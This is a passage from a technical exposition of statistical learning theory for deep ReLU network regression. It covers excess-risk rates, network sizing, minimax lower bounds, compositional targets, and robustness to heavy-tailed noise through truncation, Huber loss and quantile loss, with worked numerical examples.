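Sahoo and colleagues apply Bousquet's inequality and peeling to this term. For bounded data, they show that the excess risk relative to v̄ is at most a constant times λ²(H + log(1/δ))/n, plus twice the approximation error, where λ is the slope of the loss. Earlier analyses needed on the order of ε^(−4) samples to bring the generated distribution within ε of the true one, in a distance that measures how far probability mass has to move. This result lowers that to ε^(−2), up to logarithms and an error floor set by the approximation error, but it assumes that training finds the exact empirical minimiser.

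Their peeling argument has explicit constants of 48 and 9. In the running example, its leading term would be about 18 at n = 1,000,000, so the bound is vacuous there too. The floor is also larger than necessary, because their final bound on E‖v − v*‖² multiplies the approximation error by 27. When the data are bounded, the exact condition holds for v*, and comparing with v* directly reduces this factor to 2 in expectation, by the argument above.

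Sahoo and colleagues also trained networks with four layers of width 512 on synthetic data in 2, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. For straight paths between the starting point and the data point, the excess error fell roughly as 1/n in all four dimensions. For two kinds of curved path, the decline flattened in higher dimensions. They suggest that approximation error may contribute to the flattening, since a larger constant in front of 1/n would not change the slope. Their theorem does not cover the activation function used in these networks, so the experiment supports the rate but does not test the theorem.

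## Choosing the network size for the sample, and the rate that results

The bounds so far take the network class as given. In practice we have to choose its width and depth. A larger network approximates the target more closely, but its class has larger entropy, which raises the estimation error. The best size and the error that remains at that size therefore both depend on the number of data points.

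How closely a network can approximate a target function depends on the target, which is usually assumed to be smooth. Let m be the largest integer below β. A function on [0, 1]^d has smoothness β if its partial derivatives up to order m exist and lie in [−1, 1], and those of order m differ by at most |x − y|^(β−m) between any two points x and y. For β = 1, these are the functions with values in [−1, 1] and slope at most 1. For β = 2, the first derivatives must also have slope at most 1. The set of all functions with smoothness β is a Hölder ball. Its entropy at radius ε has order ε^(−d/β), so its entropy exponent is γ = d/β.

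### What a network of a given size can approximate

Cut the unit cube into K^d smaller cubes, and on each of them replace the target by its Taylor polynomial of degree m. The error is at most a constant times K^(−β). A ReLU network can copy this recipe: one part locates the cube that contains x, another retrieves the coefficients for that cube, and a third evaluates the polynomial. If the coefficients take about one weight per cube, then S is about K^d. The largest error has order S^(−β/d), and the squared error has order S^(−2β/d). For β = 2 and d = 4, a thousand parameters pay for between five and six cubes along each axis and a squared error of about 0.001. (Numbers in this section leave out constants and logarithms unless the text includes them.)

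Deep networks need fewer parameters because one weight can hold the digits of many coefficients, which later layers extract one after another. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that networks of width W and depth L, up to constant factors, with all weights at most 1, come within order

(W²L² log W)^(−β/d)

of every function in the Hölder ball. This holds for every β > 0 and every d, with no condition linking W and L. At fixed depth, S is proportional to W², and the squared error again has order S^(−2β/d), slightly improved by the logarithm. At fixed width, S is proportional to L and the squared error has order S^(−4β/d).

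A deep network's saving in parameters does not reduce the estimation error, because the entropy of the class also has order W²L² log W by the earlier parameter count. Each weight therefore adds more entropy in a deep network. In terms of the entropy H, the squared approximation error is H^(−2β/d) for both wide and deep networks. Nagler also proves that no ReLU network of the same width and depth does better by more than a constant factor, even if its weights can grow like a power of the width.

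### The balance

Take a fixed depth. The fast-rate theorem gives an excess risk of order

S^(−2β/d) + S log(n)/n.

Without the logarithm, the sum is smallest when S has order n^(d/(2β+d)), and both terms then have order

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The slow bound replaces S/n by √(S/n). The best size drops to n^(d/(4β+d)), and the rate becomes n^(−2β/(4β+d)), which is the rate that Jiao and colleagues derive for fixed depth. Here are the terms for β = 2, d = 4 and n = 1,000,000:

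| parameters S | approximation | estimation, fast | estimation, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The best network has 1,000 parameters and an error of order 0.001 under the fast bound, but 100 parameters and an error of order 0.01 under the slow bound. A loose statistical bound therefore overstates the error of any given network and also leads to choosing one that is too small. Under the fast bound, a network ten times larger or smaller than the best size raises the total error from 0.002 to 0.010. Putting log n back into the estimation term lowers the best size to about 270 parameters and raises the total to 0.0074.

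Depth does not change the rate. If the width is fixed, the estimation term is about S²/n and the approximation error is about S^(−4β/d), so balancing the two gives the same rate, n^(−2β/(2β+d)), with about 32 parameters instead of 1,000.

For a fixed architecture, the estimation term's dependence on S − K, where K is again the number of hidden units, also cannot be improved. Deng and colleagues show this with an asymptotic lower bound for regression with Gaussian noise.

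The dimension affects the rate far more than any of this. Halving the error takes 2^(1+d/(2β)) times as much data. For β = 2, that factor is 4 when d = 4 and 2^26, about 67 million, when d = 100. In the latter case, a million data points give a rate of n^(−1/26), or 0.59, while the all-zero network already has error at most 1. The running example has d = 10. If its target has β = 1, the rule chooses the 231-parameter network for a sample of about 690 points. The rate is then 0.34, and the explicit bounds of the previous section are all vacuous.

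### Why no method has a better rate

Stone proved in 1982 that 2β/(2β+d) is the best possible exponent for this family of targets. Jiao and colleagues prove this by constructing many targets that can't be distinguished using the data. They assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent of the inputs, and an input density that stays between two positive constants.

We divide the cube into m^d cells. In each cell, we either place a smooth bump with height of order m^(−β) or leave the function at zero. The bumps are low enough that all the resulting functions lie in the Hölder ball. By the Varshamov–Gilbert lemma, we can choose a subset of these functions such that any two differ in at least a constant fraction of the cells, and the logarithm of the subset's size is still of order m^d. The squared distance between any two functions in the subset then has order m^(−2β).

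Now suppose that the true target is a random member of the list. With Gaussian noise, one observation distinguishes two candidates f and f′ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of

P(f − f′)²/(2σ²),

which also has order m^(−2β), and n observations supply n times as much. Fano's inequality compares this with the logarithm of the length of the list. If n·m^(−2β) is at most a small fraction of m^d, every method picks the wrong candidate with a probability that stays away from zero. Any estimate of f₀ would yield a pick, namely the nearest candidate, so every estimate must have an expected squared error of order m^(−2β). The smallest m that satisfies the condition has order n^(1/(2β+d)), and the error is then n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

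For β = 2, d = 4 and a million data points, the construction has about 1,000 cells, and the balanced network has about 1,000 parameters. The data are enough to answer about 1,000 yes-or-no questions about the target.

Ou and Bölcskei use a more general result by Yang and Barron, which gives the best rate directly from the entropy H of the targets. Up to constants, the best squared error is the κ² that solves κ² = H(κ)/n. If H(κ) = κ^(−γ), then κ² = n^(−2/(2+γ)), and setting γ = d/β gives the rate above.

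The upper bound of Jiao and colleagues requires bounded noise, so they compare only its exponent with that of the lower bound. In the running example, suppose that the noise is ±1 with equal probability and |f₀| < 1. Y then has the same sign as the noise, so the noise can be subtracted to give f₀(X) exactly. For Hölder targets observed without noise, *Deep lifts* (2026) quotes a minimax rate of n^(−β/d) for the error before squaring. With β = 2 and d = 4, the squared error would be of order 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³. Least squares does not exploit this, but the lower bound does not rule out a method that does.

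### Removing the logarithms

Older upper bounds exceed the lower bound by powers of log n, which can be large. For functions of one variable with slope at most 1, the rate is n^(−2/3), and the best earlier bound for fully connected networks was (log n)⁶ times that. At n = 1,000,000, the rate is 0.0001 and (log n)⁶ is about 7 million. Their product falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 25 trillion.

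Ou and Bölcskei removed this factor. They start from an inequality that holds for any class of functions. Suppose the class contains a function within ε of the target in root mean square, and training comes within ε² of the smallest empirical risk. With Gaussian noise, the expected squared error is then at most a constant times

(1 + σ² + R²) · [ε² + (H(ε²) + 1)/n],

where R bounds the absolute values of the target and of every function in the class, and H is the entropy in the sup norm. The logarithm normally comes from H(ε²), because each weight needs about log(1/ε²) nats of precision. In a network of depth L and fixed width, though, each weight already costs a multiple of L nats, since errors grow from layer to layer. Ou and Bölcskei let the depth grow like n^(1/6), and the extra log n nats per weight then make no difference to the order. The entropy has order n^(1/3), and both terms have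 order n^(−2/3).

The networks' weights never exceed 1. The earlier argument needed arbitrarily large weights, for which the only available bound was through the VC dimension. The paper proves the result for d = 1 and states, without details, that it extends to Lipschitz functions of any number of variables.

The theorem establishes the rate using a very large network. The constants in the construction require a width of at least 61 and, at n = 1,000,000, at least 1,220 layers. Estimating a function of one variable from a million data points would then take at least 4.6 million parameters.

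Nagler extends the result to every smoothness and dimension, and to networks of any shape, including fixed depth. The difficulty was storing the Taylor coefficients. The entropy allows the network to hold about W²L² log W digits, and it has to hold about as many coefficients. Earlier constructions stored each coefficient separately with enough digits for its accuracy, which exceeds this limit by a logarithmic factor. The coefficients of a smooth function change little from one cube to the next, so Nagler's network stores only the higher-order differences between neighbouring coefficients, rounded to a single digit each, and rebuilds the coefficients by repeated summation. Approximation and entropy then match up to constants, and the inequality of Ou and Bölcskei gives the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)) without logarithmic factors.

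### Targets built from simpler functions

The rate for d = 100 is useless, and the lower bound shows that no method can repair it for general smooth targets. Any better result needs a smaller family of targets. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem of 2020 does this for compositions

f₀ = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

in which every component of g_i has smoothness β_i and depends on at most t_i of its inputs. Summing functions of one variable each is an example, and so is a binary tree that combines its inputs two at a time.

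The rate depends on how errors pass through the later functions. If a later function has a bounded slope, an error in its input grows by at most a constant factor. If it behaves like a square root near zero, an input error of 0.01 can become 0.1. The effective smoothness accounts for this by multiplying β_i by min(β_j, 1) for every later function g_j. Write β_i* for the product. The rate is the slowest of

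n^(−2β_i*/(2β_i* + t_i))

over all i. The number t_i of variables that a component uses therefore replaces d. Kengne and Wade (2025), in *A general framework for deep learning*, describe the theorem: least squares over suitably sized sparse ReLU networks reaches the best possible rate for such compositions, up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose that a function of 100 variables is a tree of two-variable functions with smoothness β = 2. Without the tree structure, the rate at n = 1,000,000 would be 0.59, and halving the error would take 67 million times as much data. With it, the rate is 0.0001, and halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. If the last function in the tree has smoothness ½, the effective smoothness of the others falls from 2 to 1, which on its own would give a rate of 0.001. The last function has a slower rate, n^(−1/3), so the overall rate is 0.01.

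The empirical risk minimiser finds from the data which variables belong together, and the network's architecture does not encode this grouping. The theorem does not cover the time needed to find the minimiser.

More recent work relaxes the other assumptions. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains rates that depend on the largest number of inputs to any component for networks without sparsity. Huang and colleagues obtain such rates for networks with more parameters than data points by limiting the product of the Frobenius norms. The required sample size then grows exponentially only with the number of inputs to the component functions. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves rates for classification that are optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

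Kengne and Wade allow dependent observations, such as a time series. For several kinds of dependence that fade quickly, the rate changes only by logarithmic factors. When the dependence fades more slowly, the effective sample size in the bound is n^(ϱ/(ϱ+1)) instead of n, where ϱ measures how fast the dependence fades. With ϱ = 1, a million dependent observations are equivalent to a thousand independent ones in the bound. Their bounds for independent data include a factor of (log n)³, which is about 2,600 at n = 1,000,000.

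Some extensions lack a matching lower bound. *Generalized Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements* (2026) proves an upper bound for compositions, but its lower bound covers only ordinary Hölder classes. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) studies target functions on a circle that are themselves deep networks of width w, depth L and bounded norm. The best possible error, divided by the noise variance, lies between orders Lw²/n and L²w² log(Lwn)/n, which leaves a gap of a factor L log(Lwn). On the same class, the neural tangent kernel method, which linearises a very wide network around its random initial weights, is exponentially worse than the best method.

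Jiao and colleagues report the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d′)), up to logarithmic factors, for inputs that lie on a smooth surface of dimension d′ inside [0, 1]^d, though the constant may still depend on d. For inputs that lie only near such a surface, one analysis replaces d′ by a projection dimension of order d′ log(d/δ)/δ², where δ is the distortion that the projection may cause. With d′ = 5, d = 1,000 and δ = ½, this is about 152 before the constant factor is included, so the rate is much slower than for a five-dimensional problem.

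Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, combine compositional structure with low-dimensional inputs. Each function in the composition may have many inputs, as long as the values it receives lie on or near a set of low Minkowski dimension, which is the power at which the number of small cubes needed to cover the set grows as the cubes shrink. The rate is the one for the hardest function in the composition, up to logarithms. They also show that a logarithm in the network's entropy is unavoidable here, because one class of networks has to serve every possible set of the given dimension.

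### Searching the whole smoothness class instead

Instead of using a network class, one could estimate a smooth function more directly by minimising the empirical risk over the Hölder ball, which contains the target and so has no approximation error. For γ = d/β < 2, localisation gives the rate n^(−2/(2+γ)), and *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2021) credits Birgé and Massart with proving in 1993 that the minimiser is optimal for classes in this regime. For γ > 2, the guarantee is only n^(−1/γ). With d = 10, β = 2 and n = 1,000,000, that is 0.063, whereas the best possible rate gives 0.019.

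The minimiser is that bad for some classes, such as the following one. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], divide the interval into n equal cells, and let h = n^(−1/γ). The class contains the zero function and every function equal to b + h or b − h on each cell, where b is a fixed number. Its entropy is at most ε^(−γ) at every radius ε ≤ 1. Two balls cover the class when ε ≥ h. When ε < h, the entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, log(2^n + 1) ≤ n = h^(−γ) < ε^(−γ).

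Suppose the target is zero and the noise is ±1 with equal probability. The best member of the second kind matches its sign in each cell to the noise there, which reduces the empirical risk by about 1.35h, because the absolute noise total averages 0.674 over all cells. Its distance from the target adds b² + h² to the risk. For γ = 5 and n = 1,000,000 we have h = 0.063, so the minimiser is a function of the second kind whenever b² is below 0.081, apart from small fluctuations. With b = 0.25 its excess risk is about 0.067. Yet the sample mean of Y has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so it is enough to distinguish 0 from 0.25.

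The error in this example is a bias, because the minimiser moves to the part of the class that has the most freedom to fit noise. Ding and colleagues report that later work confirmed the suboptimality for general classes with γ > 2 and also attributed it mainly to bias rather than variance. *On the Minimal Error of Empirical Risk Minimization* adds a lower bound showing that, for convex bounded classes with γ > 2 and inputs fixed in advance, the minimiser cannot reach the rate 1/n for any target in the class, however simple. This bound may fail when the inputs are random.

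For some classes, least squares converges faster than the general guarantee. *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions* (2019) treats classes built from sets, including the functions on [0, 1]^d that increase in every coordinate, which have γ = 2(d − 1) for d ≥ 3. For d = 3, the general guarantee is a squared error of n^(−1/4), but least squares reaches n^(−1/3), the best possible. It does so because every such function is an average of indicators of its level sets. Two indicators at root mean square distance ε differ with probability only ε², so the remainder at the end of the chain is of order ε² instead of ε. Balancing ε² against the finest link, ε·ε^(−γ/2)/√n, gives the optimal rate, ε² = n^(−2/(2+γ)).

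A network class avoids the problem for any smoothness class. Its entropy is of order S log(1/ε), so the freedom to fit noise lowers the empirical risk by only about S log(n)/n, far less than n^(−1/γ) at the chosen size. For d = 10, β = 2 and a million data points, that size is about 19,000 parameters, and both terms of the balance are 0.019. The inequality of Ou and Bölcskei also shows the difference, because it uses the entropy at radius ε² instead of ε, which at most doubles a logarithm but turns ε^(−γ) into ε^(−2γ). The argument depends only on the number of networks at each resolution, so they need not be smooth, and many are not. Other classes with logarithmic entropy and good approximation would work as well, such as the sparse combinations from a fixed dictionary of functions that Ou and Bölcskei mention.

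### What the rates assume

In these theorems, Jiao and colleagues assume that training finds the exact empirical risk minimiser. Nagler, like Ou and Bölcskei, lets the empirical risk exceed its minimum by an amount of the order of the rate itself, which is 0.001 in the example with β = 2 and d = 4. This assumption is more realistic, but nobody can check it for a real network without knowing the smallest possible empirical risk.

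The best number of parameters S depends on the smoothness β, which is unknown. Suppose d = 4 and n = 1,000,000, and the designer assumes β = 2 and uses 1,000 parameters. If β is actually 1, the error is 0.033, while the best size would give 0.020. Assuming β = 1 when it is actually 2 gives an error of 0.010 instead of 0.002. One remedy is to train networks of several sizes and compare them on fresh data. By the fast bound for a finite list, this increases the error by at most a constant factor plus a term of order log(number of sizes)/n.

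Kengne and Wade analyse another remedy, a penalty on the number of weights in use. A common version adds λ·min(|w|/τ, 1) for each weight w, so every weight with |w| above τ adds λ and tiny weights add almost nothing. Training starts from a large network, and the penalty determines the effective size. Earlier work they survey shows that, in several settings, this method reaches the optimal rate up to logarithms without requiring β to be known. The penalty also makes the minimisation harder.

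**The output has a known range.** All these theorems clip the network's output to an interval that contains the target's values, because otherwise the constant R in the inequality above would grow with the network. The noise may be Gaussian or bounded, but noise with fewer finite moments needs other arguments.

The constants do not depend on n, but they do depend on d. Nagler and Langer note that such constants typically grow exponentially with the dimension and the smoothness, but do not track the constants themselves. Nagler's newer construction needs a width and depth A times the nominal W and L, where A grows at most polynomially with d. Even polynomial growth can make the bound much worse, because the entropy is proportional to the squares of the width and depth and so grows by a factor of A⁴. If A is 10, the best balance for β = 2, d = 4 and a million data points rises from 0.002 to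 0.2.

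## Unbounded losses and heavy-tailed noise

The fast rate assumed noise in [−1, 1], but responses such as incomes, insurance claims or rainfall have no useful upper limit. Write a = g − f₀ for the error of a network g. Its excess loss at a data point is

h_g = a² − 2ξa.

In the running example |a| is at most 2, so 4 + 4|ξ| is an envelope, and its largest value in the sample grows with the largest |ξ|. If the noise has only m finite moments, meaning E|ξ|^m is finite, the largest |ξ| can be of order n^(1/m), which is 100 for m = 3 and n = 1,000,000.

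Hoeffding's, McDiarmid's and Bousquet's inequalities require a bounded range, and the contraction principle requires a loss with bounded slope, so none of them applies directly here. If the noise is independent of the inputs and has finite variance, the variance–mean condition still holds, with constant 4 + 4Eξ², so the only difficulty is rare large values.

### Cutting the envelope

Truncation deals with them by splitting each function at a level M:

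f = f·1(F ≤ M) + f·1(F > M),

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first piece never exceeds M, so the tools for bounded functions apply to it. The second piece is at most F wherever it is not zero. Its contribution to the expected supremum is therefore at most 2T(M), where T(M) = P[F·1(F > M)] is the part of the envelope's mean that comes from values above M.

Ding and colleagues symmetrise, truncate and then chain the truncated functions. Let H̄(x) be the expected value of log(2N(x)), where N(x) is the covering number at radius x in root mean square on the sample. For σ < 1/4 the simplified form of their inequality is

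E sup_f |(P_n − P) f| ≤ C { inf_ε [ε + (1/√n) ∫_ε^σ √H̄(x) dx] + inf_M [M·H̄(σ)/n + T(M)] },

up to constant factors in the radii. The first bracket is Dudley's integral with its lower cut-off, here called ε. The second bracket accounts for large values. Its first term has the form of the envelope term in the finite-class bound, with M as the envelope and the centres of a cover as the list of functions. Raising M increases that term and shrinks T(M).

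This bound uses the entropy averaged over samples, whereas the earlier bound for square-integrable envelopes uses the worst case over all distributions. The averaged entropy suits networks with unbounded weights, because the pseudo-dimension bounds the entropy on each sample.

The general form requires only that the functions have a finite moment of order q, for some q between 1 and 2, and that the envelope have a finite mean. Below the cut-off M, f² ≤ M^(2−q) |f|^q, so the truncated functions have a finite second moment even if the original variance is infinite. The entropy integral is then multiplied by √(M^(2−q)), so the same M must be used throughout the bound. When q = 2, this factor disappears and the two brackets can be minimised separately.

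Ding and colleagues also give every constant in the general form. With an envelope of 1, σ = 0.1, n = 100,000 and an entropy of 2,310 (231 parameters times a logarithm of 10), the bound is about 1.3. With the constants from the earlier proof, it was about 850 for the same class. Neither bound is informative, but a larger sample could make the new one so.

### Choosing the cut-off

Suppose the envelope has a finite m-th moment and write ‖F‖_m = (P F^m)^(1/m). Wherever F > M, F is at most F^m/M^(m−1), so T(M) ≤ ‖F‖_m^m / M^(m−1). With H for H̄(σ), this equals M·H/n when

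M = ‖F‖_m (n/H)^(1/m),

and each term is then ‖F‖_m (H/n)^(1−1/m). The earlier bound had up to n^(1/m)‖F‖_m in place of M. For H = 2,310, n = 100,000 and ‖F‖_m = 1:

| finite moments m | cut-off M | M·H/n | earlier bound, n^(1/m)·H/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.152 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.081 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 0.059 | 0.41 |
| bounded | 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

With only two finite moments, the new term is as large as Pollard's bound, so a small variance does not improve the rate, but the rate is no worse than Pollard's. For light tails, such as normal noise, the optimal M grows only logarithmically.

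*On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors* (Kuchibhotla and Patra, 2019) shows that the largest of N centred averages has order √(log N/n) if the envelope has at least two moments and log N is small compared with n. For an envelope with q moments, an older inequality gave this rate only if log N was at most of order n^(1−2/q), which is 1,000 for q = 4 and n = 1,000,000. *Worst-Case Maximal Inequalities for Heavy-tailed Random Vectors* (2026) studies the worst case over all distributions with given limits on the variance and on the envelope's q-th moment. The limit on the envelope already implies one on the variance, so a separate variance term helps only if the functions are much smaller than their envelope.

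### How one outlier misleads least squares

For excess losses, the envelope 4 + 4|ξ| does not shrink as g approaches f₀. Localisation reduces the first bracket but leaves (H/n)^(1−1/m) in the second. The fixed point for the excess risk r of a class with logarithmic entropy is therefore of order

H/n + (H/n)^(1−1/m).

For the 231-parameter network at n = 1,000,000, with H = 2,979 and constants omitted, the first term is 0.003. The second term is 0.02 for m = 3 and 0.055 for m = 2.

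The second term reflects a real weakness of least squares. Let the target be zero and X uniform on [0, 1]. The class contains the zero function and the indicators of all intervals of length at least 0.0001. The noise is symmetric with Pr(|ξ| > t) = t^(−3) for t ≥ 1, so it has every moment below the third. Among a million noise values, the largest is about 100 in absolute value. If it is positive, which has probability ½, predicting 1 instead of 0 at that point reduces the total squared loss by about 199. The shortest interval around the point contains about 99 other points, where the same change raises the total by about 99, give or take 35. The interval's indicator therefore has a smaller total loss than the true function, so least squares selects a nonzero function, and its squared error is at least 0.0001. The usual rate for a class this simple would be about 0.000001.

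*Convergence rates of least squares regression estimators with heavy-tailed errors* (Han and Wellner, 2017) also uses intervals, excluding the shortest ones, as its benchmark for this slow rate.

### Multiplier processes

Han and Wellner isolate the difficult part of the excess loss. The part a² is bounded by 4, so the earlier methods control it. The difficult part is the collection of averages P_n(ξa), one for each g, called a multiplier process because the noise ξ multiplies each function value. If the noise is independent of the inputs, a method that treats large and small noise values separately can replace it with random signs.

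First, symmetrisation replaces ξ_i with s_i|ξ_i|, at the cost of a constant factor. Then |ξ_i| is the integral over t from 0 to ∞ of 1(|ξ_i| > t), so the signed sum of |ξ_i|a(X_i) is an integral of signed sums over the points whose noise exceeds t. Independence matters here, because it makes those k points an ordinary sample of k inputs. Let ψ(k) be a concave bound on the expected supremum of a signed sum over k inputs. The expected number of points above t is n·Pr(|ξ| > t), and Jensen's inequality gives

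E sup |P_n(ξa)| ≤ (4/n) ∫_0^∞ ψ(n·Pr(|ξ| > t)) dt.

For entropy exponent γ < 2, localisation with k points gives the radius δ_k = k^(−1/(2+γ)) and a signed sum of order kδ_k² = k^(γ/(2+γ)). The smaller ball of radius δ_n lies inside this one, so the same bound applies there. Inserting it gives

n^(−2/(2+γ)) ∫_0^∞ Pr(|ξ| > t)^(γ/(2+γ)) dt,

up to a constant. The first factor is the usual squared rate. The integral is finite if the tails fall faster than t^(−(1+2/γ)), which is where the threshold of 1 + 2/γ moments comes from. With fewer moments, ψ(k) can be taken of order k^(1/m) instead, and the squared rate becomes n^(−1+1/m). In root mean square distance from the target, Han and Wellner's rate is therefore

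n^(−1/(2+γ)) + n^(−1/2+1/(2m)).

Strictly, the proof needs slightly more than m moments.

When γ = 1, as for functions of one variable with slope at most 1, the distance is n^(−1/3) if the noise has three or more moments, the same as for normal noise. With m = 2 it is n^(−1/4), so at a million data points the distance is 0.032 instead of 0.010, and the squared error is ten times larger. With m = 1.5 the variance is infinite, but the distance still tends to zero, at the slower rate n^(−1/6).

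The rate cannot be improved using the entropy alone. Han and Wellner prove a lower bound that matches it up to a factor (log n)² when m grows slowly with n. Minimising absolute instead of squared errors gives the faster rate n^(−1/(2+γ)) if the noise has median zero, a finite first moment and a smooth enough density.

### Noise that depends on the inputs

If the noise is not independent of the covariates, no number of finite noise moments guarantees the rate. Han and Wellner's example is regression on a line through the origin with ξ = sX, where s is a random sign. The error of the estimated slope is Σ s_i X_i² / Σ X_i², and X² can have much heavier tails than X. If Pr(|X| > x) = x^(−2.2), for example, the variance of X is finite but the slope error falls only like n^(−0.09), so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

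The noise here has conditional variance X², which is unbounded, whereas Kuchibhotla and Patra assume bounded conditional variance and bounded functions. For classes with sup-norm entropy exponent γ < 2, they recover Han and Wellner's rate while allowing the noise to depend on the inputs in other ways. Their proof truncates the noise separately in each shell of the peeling argument.

They also show that smoothness reduces the effect of heavy tails. Suppose that any function in the class within distance δ of the target in root mean square differs from it by at most order δ^θ at every input. For functions of one variable with slope at most 1, θ is 2/3. A difference of height h has slope at most 2, so it stays above h/2 on an interval of length at least h/4. Then δ² is at least of order h³, so h is at most of order δ^(2/3). Such a class cannot contain a tall narrow spike that fits one outlier,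 and the noise term becomes n^(−1/((2−θ)/(1−1/m) + θγ)). With θ = 2/3, γ = 1 and m = 2, this is n^(−0.3), compared with n^(−1/4) without the smoothness condition (θ = 0). The usual rate then needs 7/3 moments instead of 3.

### The phase diagram

Ding and colleagues extend these results to noise with any m > 1, to γ ≥ 2, and to targets outside the class. They assume that the conditional moment of order min(m, 2) is bounded. Up to logarithms, the expected distance from the target is at most of order

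ñ^(−min(1/(2+γ), 1/(2γ))) + ñ^(−1/((2−θ)/(1−1/m) + θγ)) + approximation error,

where ñ is n divided by the constant in front of the entropy. Their diagram plots m against γ and marks which term dominates. The table gives the boundary for classes with no smoothness (θ = 0) and for Hölder balls (θ = 2/(2+γ)).

| γ | distance without heavy tails | moments needed, θ = 0 | moments needed, Hölder ball |
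|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | n^(−0.4) | 5 | 2.33 |
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | 3 | 2.33 |
| 2 | n^(−1/4) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | n^(−1/8) | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Least squares over a richer class can keep its rate under heavier-tailed noise, because that rate is already slow. Network classes are at the opposite end, with γ = 0 and, if the weights are unlimited, θ = 0. Noise with only m finite moments then slows least squares down, however large m is. The distance has order ñ^(−1/2+1/(2m)), where ñ is roughly n/(LW)².

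The requirement m > 1 is close to necessary. Even in linear regression, if the noise has only a first moment, the worst-case error of every method stays above a positive constant.

### Huber loss

One can truncate in the loss instead of in the proof. For a residual u, the Huber loss is u²/2 if |u| ≤ τ and τ|u| − τ²/2 otherwise. Its slope is at most τ in absolute value, so the excess loss in the running example is at most 2τ, however large the noise. But if the noise is skewed, the truncation moves the minimiser away from the mean. The shift is at most of order E[|ξ|·1(|ξ| > τ)], which is at most of order τ^(1−m) by the same calculation as for T(M).

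Fan, Gu and Zhou (2022), in *How do noise tails impact on deep ReLU networks?*, measure this trade-off for ReLU networks and m ≥ 2. Let ν = LW/√n, the statistical error under normal noise up to logarithms. Their bound on the distance from the target has order

approximation error + τ^(1−m) + min(ν√τ, ν^(1−1/m)).

Least squares is the case τ = ∞. Balancing the last two terms gives τ = ν^(−2/(2m−1)) and an error of order ν^(1−1/(2m−1)). For m = 2 that is ν^(2/3), compared with ν^(1/2) for least squares. The running example has LW = 30, so ν = 0.01 at nine million data points. Without constants and logarithms, the two terms are:

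| threshold τ | bias | statistical error | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.222 |
| 34 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| ∞ (least squares) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The best threshold reduces the total by only 12% here, and a threshold of 5 more than doubles it. The gain grows slowly, and at ν = 0.001 the best total is 0.019, compared with 0.032 for least squares.

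The network size should also account for the tails. For a target with smoothness β = 2 in d = 4 dimensions, with m = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the squared error at the best size is 0.01 for least squares, 0.004 for Huber loss with the best threshold, and 0.001 under normal noise. If the noise is symmetric, there is no bias, and a fixed threshold reaches the rate for normal noise.

Fan and colleagues prove that their bound is tight up to logarithmic factors. They construct a network that fits the outliers with narrow spikes and so has a smaller empirical loss than the true function. Deep networks are thus vulnerable to heavy tails because they can approximate rough functions.

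### How reliable the estimate is

Huber loss also makes large errors much rarer. For the mean of n numbers with finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the sample average is within 100 standard errors of the true mean with 99.99% confidence, and for some distributions that guarantee is close to the best possible. Robust estimators have a sub-Gaussian guarantee, which replaces the 100 with a constant times √log(2/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. For δ = 0.0001, the square root is about 3.1.

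Fan and colleagues prove a sub-Gaussian guarantee for Huber networks if the threshold τ is at most of order ν^(−2/m). For larger τ, the failure probability in their bound falls only polynomially, as it does for least squares, and a τ chosen from the data can easily be that large. Ding and colleagues use their maximal inequality to prove the sub-Gaussian guarantee for every τ above a fixed constant. In their bound, higher confidence increases only the statistical term, whereas in Fan and colleagues' bound it also multiplies the approximation error and the bias.

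Their theorem also covers noise with infinite variance. For 1 < m < 2 the statistical error is τ/√ñ instead of √(τ/ñ), so the threshold must be smaller. Balancing this error against the bias gives the rate ñ^(−1/2+1/(2m)), which matches least squares, so in this range the guarantee improves only the confidence. The exponent approaches 1/4 as m rises to 2, then jumps to 1/3 at m = 2. This jump is probably an artefact of the proof, which replaces the variance of the clipped noise by its largest possible value, τ², whenever m is below 2.

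### Quantile loss

Estimating a quantile removes the moment conditions. At level q, the quantile loss is q times the size of the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − q times its size when the prediction is too high. At q = ½ this is half the absolute error. The slope of the quantile loss is at most 1 in absolute value, so the excess loss is at most |g − f₀|, which does not depend on the noise.

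Madrid Padilla, Tansey and Chen (2020), in *Quantile regression with ReLU Networks*, show that ReLU networks trained with this loss reach minimax rates for broad families of targets, including under heavy-tailed noise. Ding and colleagues add a sub-Gaussian guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance from the true quantile function is at most of order √(log(2/δ)/ñ) plus the approximation error, up to logarithms. They assume that the density of Y given X is bounded, and bounded away from zero near the quantile, but they do not assume that Y has any finite moments. The method is limited because it estimates a quantile rather than the mean. The median equals the mean for symmetric noise, but the two can be far apart for skewed quantities such as insurance claims.

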